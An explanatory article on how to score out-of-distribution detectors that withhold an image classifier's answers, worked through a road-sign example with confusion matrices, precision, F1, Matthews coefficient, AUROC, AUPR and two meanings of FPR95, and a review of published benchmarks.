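# How to score out-of-distribution detectors that gate a classifier's outputs

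## What does a detector do when it gates a classifier?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits or a few dozen types of road sign. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples and then use on unlabelled inputs, some of which may belong to no class on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with such inputs. It pairs the classifier with a detector, which measures how much an input differs from the training data and withholds the classifier's answer when the input is too different. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, but research on classifiers that may decline to answer is much older.

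Without a detector, a classifier answers every time. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which turns raw class scores (the logits) into positive probabilities that add up to one. All of that probability must go to classes on the classifier's list, and because softmax exponentiates the logits, a small lead in the logits can become a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a small network they had trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit a probability of 91% on average.

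### One input, from camera to dashboard

Suppose a car has a camera and a classifier trained on German road signs. Software finds a sign in the camera image, crops it and passes the crop to the classifier. The classifier computes one logit per class, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, such as "speed limit 50".

For the same crop, the detector computes a novelty score s(x), where higher means more novel, and compares it with a threshold τ that the developers fixed beforehand. If s(x) > τ, the detector raises an alarm and the system withholds the classifier's answer. Otherwise the answer goes unchanged to the dashboard or the driving software. A detector of this kind cannot correct a wrong answer because it has no better one to offer.

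*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) also gives outliers high scores. Many other papers use the opposite convention. For example, *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a software tool for tuning and comparing detectors, raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. The choice makes no substantive difference, but a "high threshold" means few alarms under the first convention and many under the second.

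Developers often set the threshold τ without any OOD examples. They score familiar inputs with the detector and choose τ so that a large share of them, say 95%, would get through. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets its threshold this way. The procedure controls how often people will get false alarms about ordinary signs, provided that the signs on the road resemble those in the sample. It does not measure how many strange signs the detector will catch.

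Whoever designs the rest of the system decides what replaces a withheld answer. Yang and colleagues have in mind a car that warns the driver and hands over control, though this helps little if the driver is not paying attention. Hendrycks and Gimpel mention a medical model that refers difficult cases to a person. A speed-limit display could go blank. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that human intervention and safe fallbacks both need an architecture that can route decisions in real time, so the system has to be designed with the detector in mind.

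A withheld answer may also matter less than it seems, because a moving car sees the same sign many times. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a sign reader for 41 classes that runs on a small computer on the dashboard. It has an "unknown" label, which partly serves as an alarm. The system keeps the last five predictions for each sign it is tracking and locks a label once it has appeared often enough and with enough confidence. After that, "unknown" predictions cannot replace a locked sign class. Scores from single pictures would therefore give a poor idea of what the driver sees.

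### Where the novelty score comes from

Detectors differ mainly in what they look at. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them into those that examine the input itself, those that examine the network's intermediate features, and those that use only its outputs. Three scores come up again and again:

- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) score takes the highest class probability and puts a minus sign in front of it, so that low confidence counts as high novelty.
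- The energy score works on the logits f₁, f₂, … before softmax: E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ). Higher energy means more novel.
- The Mahalanobis score uses the features, the internal numbers from which the network derives its logits. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each training class and measures how far the new input lies from them.

A made-up classifier with three classes shows the difference between MSP and energy. For logits of 10, 2 and 1, the highest softmax probability is about 0.9995 and the energy is about −10. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but raises the energy to about −5. If familiar inputs tend to produce large logits, the energy score therefore keeps useful information that softmax discards. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training does lower the energy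 of training inputs. They give the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. One of its own test pictures had a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number had a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. One pair is weak evidence, and energy's advantage was not uniform in their full results. On photographs of textures, the softmax score did better on two of their three measures.

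### What counts as in or out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different one. "Distribution" here means the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, that is, which pictures turn up, how often, and with which classes. This distribution can change in more than one way, with quite different effects on the classifier.

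Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that is not among the classifier's labels, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines semantic shift as the case where the new labels and the training labels do not overlap.

Under covariate shift, a familiar class has an unfamiliar appearance, as when a German stop sign is in thick fog. The distribution of pictures P(X) has changed, but the relation P(Y | X) between a picture and its correct label has not, because a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. The classifier may well read it correctly. Hodge and colleagues list causes ranging from the weather to a camera that has begun to blur, and they also mention a model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night.

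An attacker designs adversarial inputs to make the classifier fail. For example, the attacker might change the pixels in an image of a stop sign too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier reports a different sign with high confidence. Yang and colleagues count this as a form of covariate shift because the true class stays the same. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) puts it in a separate category because the intent is malicious.

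An attacker can target the detector as well as the classifier. *HALO* (2025) reports an experiment that used German traffic signs as the familiar inputs. A detector trained with extra outlier images scored 98.76 on unaltered images but 4.75 under one kind of attack. A score of 100 means perfect separation and 50 means chance, so the attack almost completely reversed the detector's ranking. *HALO*'s proposed method fell only from 99.75 to 98.32 in the same experiment.

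Semantic and covariate shift can occur together, as with a Chinese sign in fog, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. The video that Mishra and colleagues recorded as their OOD condition contains both shifts. It shows known kinds of sign in unusual shapes, materials or lettering, as well as kinds absent from the training set.

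The German stop sign in fog is literally an OOD input if the training data contained no fog. According to Yang and colleagues, though, most research reserves the label for semantic shift, because a classifier should be able to handle fog but cannot handle a class it lacks. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse anything that departs from its training data. Detectors do not make this distinction very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counted inputs from known classes under covariate shift as ID and found that the leading detectors of the time tended to flag them anyway. Researchers also disagree about whether "OOD" is defined precisely enough to judge detectors by.

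### How researchers build a test

Nobody can draw a fair sample of everything that is not a German road sign, so the standard test uses a different dataset to stand for OOD inputs, an approach that goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. Researchers train the classifier on one part of a labelled dataset and use the rest, which the classifier has never seen, to stand for ID inputs. The detector gives every ID and OOD picture a novelty score, and the researchers measure how well the scores separate the two groups. For their digit classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel used letters, handwritten characters, shrunken black-and-white photographs and two sorts of random noise as OOD inputs.

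Yang and colleagues stress that the two piles must not share a class. If the OOD pile contained German stop signs, a detector would score lower for letting them through.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier ran a test of this kind on road signs. Their ID data came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has roughly 40,000 pictures in 43 classes. Their OOD data came from eight sources, including photographs of scenes, pictures of plants and animals, and pure noise. Most of the detectors they tried, including MSP, separated the two sets almost perfectly. This is good evidence that a detector can tell road signs from other pictures, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle the Chinese sign, which has a pole, a border and a pictogram like any other. Azeem and colleagues call the first situation a "new world", where the whole setting is foreign to the classifier, and the second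 an "unseen object" in a familiar setting.

Several variants bring the test closer to the second situation or to covariate shift. Researchers can leave some classes out of training and use those as the OOD pile, for instance by training on six of the ten digits and testing on the other four. They can also distort ID pictures with noise, blur or extra brightness, but then they have to decide how much distortion makes a picture OOD. For each of three ID datasets, Guérin and colleagues built three OOD sets from other datasets, three from distortions and three from adversarial attacks, 27 in all. Some OOD pictures don't closely resemble the conditions they represent. *HALO* uses photographs of textures to represent conditions such as fog on the road, but a close-up of a surface is not much like a sign in fog. Test datasets can also contain errors, such as pictures in the wrong pile.

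### Two ways to fail

A gated classifier can output a wrong answer, as when the detector misses the Chinese sign and the dashboard shows a German speed limit. It can also withhold a correct one, as when the detector flags a foggy stop sign that the classifier had read correctly. Guérin and colleagues connect the first failure with safety and the second with availability, an engineering term for a system's readiness to deliver correct service.

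A detector can easily avoid just one of the two failures without looking at the picture. If the threshold is below every possible score, the detector always alarms. No bad answer gets through, but no good one does either, so the car might as well have no sign reader. If the threshold is above every possible score, the detector never alarms. The system then withholds no good answers, but it makes all the bare classifier's confident mistakes on signs from elsewhere.

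A useless detector can therefore get a perfect score in a report that covers only one of the failures. Its overall accuracy can also be high. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that when one kind of input is far more common than the other, a detector that always guesses the common kind will be right most of the time. If nearly every sign on a road is German, a detector that never alarms is right about nearly every sign.

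Between the two extremes, moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. Lowering τ can only add alarms, some for inputs the classifier would have got wrong and some for inputs it would have got right. Reducing both failures at once requires a better novelty score. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise developers to specify the share of false alarms the system may raise and the share of OOD inputs it must catch at the same setting, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector".

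## What are the possible outcomes of an alarm, and how are they counted?

To check such a specification, developers count alarms on test inputs whose origin they know. Suppose they test the sign reader on 10,000 signs, of which 9,000 are ID and 1,000 are OOD. The ID signs are ordinary German signs like those in its training data. The OOD signs each belong to a class that the classifier does not have, like the Chinese sign. A hypothetical detector, A, gates the classifier with one fixed threshold and raises 450 alarms on the ID signs and 700 on the OOD signs.

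### Four outcomes

An input is either ID or OOD, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Statisticians call the table that counts each outcome a confusion matrix.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input | 700 (true positives) | 300 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| ID input | 450 (false positives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
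| Total | 1,150 | 8,850 | 10,000 |

A "positive" in this table is an alarm, and it is "true" if the input was OOD. Some papers reverse these labels. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats ID inputs as the positives, so a true-positive rate of 95% there means that 95% of ID inputs pass without an alarm. That is a false-alarm rate of 5%, not a detection rate of 95%.

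Two rates come from the rows of the table. The detection rate is 700/1,000, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 450/9,000, or 5%.

A driver whose display has just gone blank may want to know how likely it is that the sign really is an unknown one. That probability is 61%, because 700 of the 1,150 inputs in the alarm column were OOD. The other 39% were ordinary German signs. Detector A flags only one German sign in twenty, but it receives nine times as many German signs as unknown ones, so false alarms make up a large share of its alarms.

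### Why the same alarm means less when novel inputs are rare

One unknown sign in ten is a lot for a German road. Suppose instead that 1% of the 10,000 signs are OOD, so 100 are unknown and 9,900 are German. Detector A still catches 70% of the unknown signs (70 alarms) and still flags 5% of the German ones (495 alarms). Now only 70 of the 565 alarms, or 12%, are for OOD inputs.

The detector scores each picture separately, so its chance of flagging a Chinese sign does not depend on how many other Chinese signs are on the road. With a tenth as many unknown signs, there are a tenth as many detections and misses, so the ratio between them stays the same. The share of alarms that are OOD does depend on how common each kind of input is, because both OOD and in-distribution inputs can raise alarms.

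*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, gives the general formula. If π is the OOD share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are OOD = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The same relation is simpler in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a sign is unknown are π to 1 − π. An alarm multiplies these odds by d/f, which is 0.70/0.05 = 14 for detector A. Odds of 1 to 9 become 14 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 14 to 99. To get back to 61% on the second road without losing any detections, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

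Real detectors can differ this much too. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, an ensemble of several image detectors had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times that of one detector used alone. If 1% of incoming images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter for the same reason, as *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out. If detector A's rate rose from 5% to 6% on the second road, it would raise 99 more false alarms, which is more than all its correct alarms. The rate can rise even if nobody changes the threshold. The rates stay constant only as long as the mix of inputs within each row does, and a detector with a single threshold may flag some familiar classes more often than others. If it flags 2% of speed-limit signs and 10% of warning signs, its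 overall false-alarm rate would be 8.4% on a mountain road where four in five signs are warnings and the rest are speed limits. The detection rate can also change with the mix of unfamiliar signs, since Austrian signs look much more like German ones than Chinese signs do.

The OOD share of a test set is usually arbitrary and depends on how someone assembled the set. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* describes the same problem in medicine, where the proportion of sick patients in a study depends on how many healthy controls the researchers included. If a detector is tested on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, few of its alarms may be false, but a carmaker can infer very little from this about how many would be false on the road. The carmaker can take the two rates from the test, but has to estimate the OOD share on the road separately.

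Detector A is still useful on the second road, because without it the classifier would answer all 100 unknown signs. But it also raises 495 false alarms, and Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

### Eight outcomes once the classifier's answer counts

The four-way table does not show whether the classifier was right. Suppose the classifier misreads 900 of the 9,000 German signs, and 180 of detector A's 450 alarms on German signs are for signs it misread. The table counts those 180 as false alarms because the signs were familiar, but each one blocked a wrong answer, such as a scratched "speed limit 30" sign appearing on the dashboard as 80. Only the other 270 alarms blocked a correct answer.

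Cases with no alarm need the same correction. The classifier misread 720 of the 8,550 German signs that raised no alarm. The detector correctly treated those 720 signs as familiar, so the driver was shown the wrong speed limits.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scores every decision twice, once on the specific task of recognising OOD inputs and once on the overall task of preventing a failure. There are eight cases, because the input can be in-distribution or OOD, the detector can raise an alarm or not, and the classifier's answer can be right or wrong.

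| Input | Alarm? | Classifier's answer | Score for detecting novelty | Score for preventing errors | Detector A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | yes | right | false positive | false positive | 270 |
| ID | yes | wrong | false positive | true positive | 180 |
| ID | no | right | true negative | true negative | 7,830 |
| ID | no | wrong | true negative | false negative | 720 |
| OOD | yes | right | true positive | false positive | 0 |
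| OOD | yes | wrong | true positive | true positive | 700 |
| OOD | no | right | false negative | true negative | 0 |
| OOD | no | wrong | false negative | false negative | 300 |

For the last two rows, Ferreira and colleagues print the right labels, but their explanation is confused because it mentions a detection that did not happen. The labels follow from what reaches the dashboard. If a stop sign in fog raises no alarm and the classifier reads it correctly, the detector has missed an OOD input, but the driver gets a correct answer, so the case is a true negative for preventing errors. If the classifier misreads the sign, the driver gets a wrong answer, and the case is a false negative on both scores.

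Ferreira and colleagues make an exception for novel classes, where an alarm always counts as a true positive and the absence of one always counts as a false negative, because the classifier cannot answer correctly. Two rows are therefore empty for detector A, whose OOD inputs all belong to novel classes. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) differs slightly in leaving the classifier's accuracy on such inputs undefined instead of setting it to zero, which does not affect the alarms. In its experiment, a detector with a threshold fixed in advance flagged 86% of pictures from one set of novel classes and 90% from another.

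The two empty rows gain entries once the OOD inputs include familiar classes under fog, blur or noise. In their experiments, Guérin and colleagues found that a perfect OOD detector's alarms on novel classes would all have stopped errors, but a sizeable part of its alarms on other kinds of OOD input would have withheld correct answers.

Detector A scores quite differently when we count errors instead of OOD inputs. The classifier gives 1,900 wrong answers, 900 on German signs and 1,000 on unknown ones. The detector stops 880 of these errors, or 46%, well below its 70% detection rate. But 77% of its alarms stop an error, although only 61% are for OOD inputs.

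The gap is larger on the road with 1% unknown signs. If the classifier and detector treat German signs as before, 198 of the 495 false alarms there fall on misread signs. Adding the 70 detections gives 268 useful alarms out of 565, or 47%, compared with 12% when counted by novelty. A percentage of "correct alarms" is therefore unclear unless its author says whether alarms were counted by novelty or by error.

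### What precision, recall, F1 and the Matthews coefficient hide

Papers usually condense the confusion matrix into one or two numbers. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the true and false positives and negatives, the common ones are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives that raise an alarm. When the positives are OOD inputs, it is the detection rate.
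- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The last one is an ordinary correlation between whether each input was OOD and whether it raised an alarm. It is +1 when the detector is always right, −1 when it is always wrong, and 0 when alarms are unrelated to whether inputs are OOD.

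The table below gives the scores of detector A for three OOD shares. The detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate 5% throughout.

| OOD share | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, rises as precision falls sharply. It is still a poor score in the last row, because a detector that never alarmed would reach 0.99.

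Precision does not count misses, so a detector that raised only one alarm in 10,000 signs would have a precision of 100% if that alarm was correct. Precision should also be compared with the OOD share of the test set, because a detector that alarms at random has a precision equal to that share. On a test set that is 80% OOD, a precision of 81% is barely better than guessing.

Recall has the opposite weakness, because false alarms do not enter into it. A detector that flags every sign has perfect recall.

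F1 includes both kinds of mistake but leaves out the true negatives, which are the 8,550 ordinary signs that detector A correctly let through. F1 therefore depends on which class the author calls positive. With OOD as the positive class, detector A's F1 on the original 10,000 signs is 0.65. With ID as the positive class, the same four counts give 0.96. A detector that flags every input, and so doesn't separate OOD from ID at all, still gets an F1 of 0.67 on a test set that is half OOD.

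The Matthews coefficient avoids these problems. Swapping the classes leaves it unchanged, which is one reason *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends it over F1 for unbalanced data. A detector that flags everything gets no credit, because the denominator is zero and people usually set the undefined coefficient to 0.

The coefficient still falls from 0.67 to 0.28 in the table even though the detector stays the same, so researchers cannot compare coefficients from test sets with different OOD shares. It also doesn't show which kind of mistake the detector makes more often. On the evenly divided test set, detector A misses 1,500 unknown signs and raises 250 false alarms. A detector that missed 250 unknown signs and raised 1,500 false alarms would have the same coefficient, although a carmaker would not consider the two interchangeable.

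Mistakes in the labels also affect all of these numbers. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) names imperfect reference labels and varying prevalence as common reasons why measured accuracy differs from true accuracy. Suppose 50 of the 9,000 signs labeled as German belonged to an unknown class, and detector A flagged 35 of them. The test would count those 35 correct detections as false alarms, so measured precision would be 61% when true precision was 64%.

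The simplest protection is to publish the counts, because readers can't recover them from an F1 score or a Matthews coefficient alone. With the counts, readers can calculate all four scores for any OOD share.

### A benchmark from 2021 and what has followed

Ferreira and colleagues put their double count to use in a large experiment. They built 79 test datasets from German traffic signs, Belgian traffic signs and CIFAR-10. These covered novel classes, noise, severe sensor failures, adversarial attacks, and shifts in appearance such as snow or rotation. The classifier was a LeNet, an old and small design with about 100,000 adjustable parameters. They tested three detectors, which they call safety monitors:

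- ALOOC learns to redraw familiar pictures and flags those it redraws badly.
- Outside-the-box records the range of values inside the network during training and flags inputs that fall outside it.
- ODIN flags inputs for which a rescaled version of the softmax confidence is low.

In the three tests with novel classes, the monitors detected novelty poorly, with Matthews coefficients between 0.01 and 0.23. On German signs alone, with no OOD inputs, adding a monitor lowered the classifier's coefficient from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. As the authors note, some loss was to be expected. When a classifier is nearly always right, an alarm has few errors to stop and many correct answers to withhold. But drops this large mean that the monitors often withheld correct answers.

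The benchmark also shows how the OOD share affects precision in published data. ALOOC had a precision of 0.17 when Belgian signs were the OOD inputs and 0.81 when CIFAR-10 pictures were. Its rates were similar in the two tests, catching 51% and 63% of the OOD inputs with false-alarm rates of 50% and 56%. Solving the formula above for π gives an OOD share of about 17% in the first test and 79% in the second, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in precision. The same check reveals a likely error in the ODIN results. The CIFAR-10 test lists a precision of 0.17 with nearly every picture flagged, which is impossible on a set that is 79% OOD.

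ALOOC reached a coefficient of 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow (and −0.28 in heavy fog), so Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one is too broad even for their own data. It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the methods, because a LeNet gives a detector weak features. The paper lists the lack of larger networks as a limitation.

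The thresholds are a bigger problem. The original papers did not supply usable ones, so the researchers testing the detectors set their own, using only ID data because a developer cannot count on having OOD examples. That restriction was sound, but the rules they chose were flawed. For ALOOC, they set the threshold at the average redrawing error for each class. Unless the errors are heavily skewed, about half of all familiar pictures lie above their class average, so this rule would produce a false-alarm rate near 50%. For ODIN, they used the lowest confidence found on the training pictures, which should have produced almost no false alarms on similar pictures. Instead, it flagged 99% of the familiar German signs in the test with Belgian ones, which suggests that something in the set-up went wrong. Choosing each threshold so that 95% of held-out familiar pictures got through would have been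 a fairer test.

Newer work uses stronger classifiers and sets the threshold more carefully. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) paired eight detectors with a vision transformer, a much larger network already trained on a big image collection. They measured the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, the same as detector A's, and averaged over 100 repetitions. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and no OOD examples in training, the Mahalanobis score detected 99.7% of texture photographs and 77% of pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. The energy score detected 95% and 69%.

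So the near-random results of 2021 do not hold for detectors in general, but performance still depends heavily on the task. When the researchers swapped the two collections and used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis score detected only 41% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and the energy score 15%. If 10% of inputs were OOD, about 48% of the Mahalanobis alarms and 25% of the energy alarms would be correct.

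Urrea-Castaño and colleagues count novelty only, so their results fill the four-way table but not the eight-way one. The closest recent match for the full count is a 2026 experiment by Dario and colleagues, who tested a model that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The model does object detection rather than classification, and they count a picture as an error if the model misses the runway or marks something else as one. They report three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), each a share of all pictures. "Safety gain" is the share on which an alarm stops an error, "residual hazard" the share on which an error gets through, and "availability cost" the share on which an alarm withholds a correct answer. For detector A, these shares would be 8.8%, 10.2% and 2.7%.

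The first test used 2,212 undistorted pictures, about a fifth of them taken from aircraft positions or angles outside the range the system was designed for. The runway model made errors on 20.2% of all the pictures. An OOD monitor that checked simple properties such as brightness and saturation stopped errors on 4.1% of the pictures and withheld correct answers on 15.0%. A second monitor, which checked the model's logits, stopped errors on 4.0% of the pictures but withheld correct answers on only 6.6%.

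Dario and colleagues then added artificial noise to the same pictures, and the results show most clearly why the split by correctness matters. Under mild noise the OOD monitor's detection rate was 99.8%, but the model still found the runway correctly in most of the pictures, so the alarms stopped errors on 32% of the pictures and withheld correct answers on 68%. Under the heaviest noise the monitor flagged every picture, and the share of alarms that stopped an error rose to 82%, almost entirely because the runway model made more errors.

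## What do AUROC and the other ranking scores show, and what changes once a threshold is fixed?

Detector A's counts all come from one threshold, and its developers could have chosen another. Most papers on OOD detection avoid this choice by reporting a score that covers every threshold, and many also report one error rate at an agreed setting.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold.

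A small test might have four ID inputs, which score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs, which score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. A threshold above 0.8 produces no alarms. Lowering it past each score adds one alarm.

| Threshold just below | Input that now raises an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | OOD | 25% | 0% |
| 0.7 | OOD | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | ID | 50% | 25% |
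| 0.5 | OOD | 75% | 25% |
| 0.4 | OOD | 100% | 25% |
| 0.3 | ID | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | ID | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | ID | 100% | 100% |

The curve goes up a step for each OOD input and right a step for each ID input. AUROC is the area under this curve. Here, one strip of width 0.25 and height 0.5 and three strips of width 0.25 and height 1 add up to 0.875.

Comparing the inputs in pairs gives the same number. Each strip belongs to one ID input, and its height is the share of OOD inputs that score higher. The total area is therefore the share of all OOD–ID pairs in which the OOD input scores higher. The OOD inputs at 0.4 and 0.5 each outscore three of the four ID inputs, and those at 0.7 and 0.8 each outscore all four, for a total of 14 pairs out of 16, or 0.875. In general, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting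 as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare a softmax score that runs from −1 to 0 with an energy score that has no fixed range. The OOD share of the test set doesn't affect it either, because each axis of the ROC curve uses only in-distribution inputs or only OOD inputs. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors on the same data before anyone has decided how to use them.

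A carmaker, however, will run the detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can behave differently there. Suppose another detector gives the ID inputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and the OOD inputs 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It also ranks 14 of the 16 pairs correctly. It can catch three of the four OOD inputs without any false alarms, while the original detector could catch only two. But to catch all four, it must flag half of the ID inputs, compared with a quarter for the original.

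Detector A's detection rate of 70% at a false-alarm rate of 5% is one point on its ROC curve. Since the curve never falls, the area under it, the AUROC, could be anything from 0.665 to 0.985. Calculating a detection rate from an AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If ID and OOD scores formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to a detection rate of 75% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 50% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A carmaker that can tolerate at most 5% false alarms will never use the right-hand 95% of the curve, where most of the area lies.

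### AUPR and the OOD share

The precision–recall curve replaces the false-alarm rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The area under the curve, called AUPR, is commonly calculated by lowering the threshold past each OOD input in turn and averaging the precision at those points. In the tiny test, precision is 1 at the OOD scores 0.8 and 0.7, 3/4 at 0.5 and 4/5 at 0.4, so the AUPR is 0.89.

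Now suppose that ten ID inputs, instead of one, have each of the four ID scores. The AUROC is still 0.875. Catching the OOD input at 0.5 now produces ten false alarms instead of one, so the precision falls to 3/13 there and to 4/14 at 0.4. The AUPR drops to 0.63, although the detector gives every input the same score as before.

A detector that scores at random has an AUPR of about the share of positives in the test set, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, tested detectors on graphs, which are collections of linked items. The detector ODIN ranked inputs almost at random on two of their datasets, with AUROCs of 50% on Pubmed and 52% on Coauthor, but its AUPRs were 5% and 56%. The energy score's AUPR of 28% on Pubmed is therefore a much better result than ODIN's 56% on Coauthor.

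AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive, so careful researchers report both versions. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated a detector whose AUPR was 93% with ID as the positive class and 64% with OOD as positive. If a test set has the same share of OOD inputs as real driving, the version with OOD as positive shows more directly than AUROC how far a driver could trust an alarm, but test sets seldom have that share.

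### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is short for the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. Papers use the name for two different measurements:

- With ID as the positive class, the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through with them. For detector A this is 30%, because it flags exactly 5% of the German signs and misses 300 of the 1,000 unknown ones.
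- With OOD as the positive class, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm at that setting. Detector A's counts don't determine this number, because its developers would have to lower the threshold to get from 70% to 95%.

On the ROC curve, the ID-positive version is 100% minus the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. The OOD-positive version is the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate. If detector A's scores formed two bell curves of equal width, both versions would give 30%. If the OOD scores were twice as spread out as the ID scores, which is quite possible because unknown signs are so varied, the OOD-positive version would give 72% while the ID-positive version stayed at 30%.

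In both versions of FPR95, lower is better and random scores give 95%, so a reader can't tell from the number which version a paper used. The choice can change which detector scores better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated two detectors with the same AUROC of 84.7%. The first had an ID-positive FPR95 of 46% and an OOD-positive FPR95 of 61%, while the second had an ID-positive FPR95 of 80% and an OOD-positive FPR95 of 46%.

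Both versions of FPR95 were still in use in 2026. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) use the OOD-positive version in *OOD-RL-Bench*, defining FPR95 as the share of normal scores that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of abnormal ones. They cite the original ODIN paper and the OpenOOD benchmark as precedents, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that both treat ID as positive.

*MorphSNN* (Huang, Duan et al., 2026) appears to use the ID-positive version. It tests five scores on recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. The ID inputs are hand gestures, and there are three OOD datasets. All five FPR95 values for one OOD dataset are multiples of 0.1%, as shares of 1,000 inputs would be, but those for the other two are not. Shares of the ID inputs would have the same denominator in all three tests, so the values are almost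 certainly shares of the OOD inputs.

Only the ID-positive threshold can be set without OOD data. To find the threshold that catches 95% of unknown signs, developers need a collection of unknown signs, and the result holds only for signs like those. The OOD-positive version is a reasonable way to measure how many false alarms a required detection rate would cause, but the result depends on the OOD dataset both for the threshold and for what counts as 95%.

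FPR95 and AUROC usually rank two detectors in the same order when one is much better, but not always when they are close. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the energy score had a higher AUROC than MSP on the Cora dataset (83.1% against 82.6%), but MSP had the better FPR95 (62.4% against 65.2%). Huang and colleagues report a larger reversal on recordings of lip movements, where MSP had a higher AUROC than a rival score called SCP (79.5% against 76.0%), but SCP had the better FPR95 (25.6% against 35.6%).

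### AUTC, a score that penalises narrow gaps

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC ignores how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. A perfect AUROC only means that at least one threshold separates the ID and OOD inputs in the test. If every ID input scored 0.50 and every OOD input 0.51, the AUROC would be 1, but a threshold just outside that gap would make the detector flag every input or none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues expect inputs to be more varied in use than in a test, so they want a detector to have a wide range of workable thresholds.

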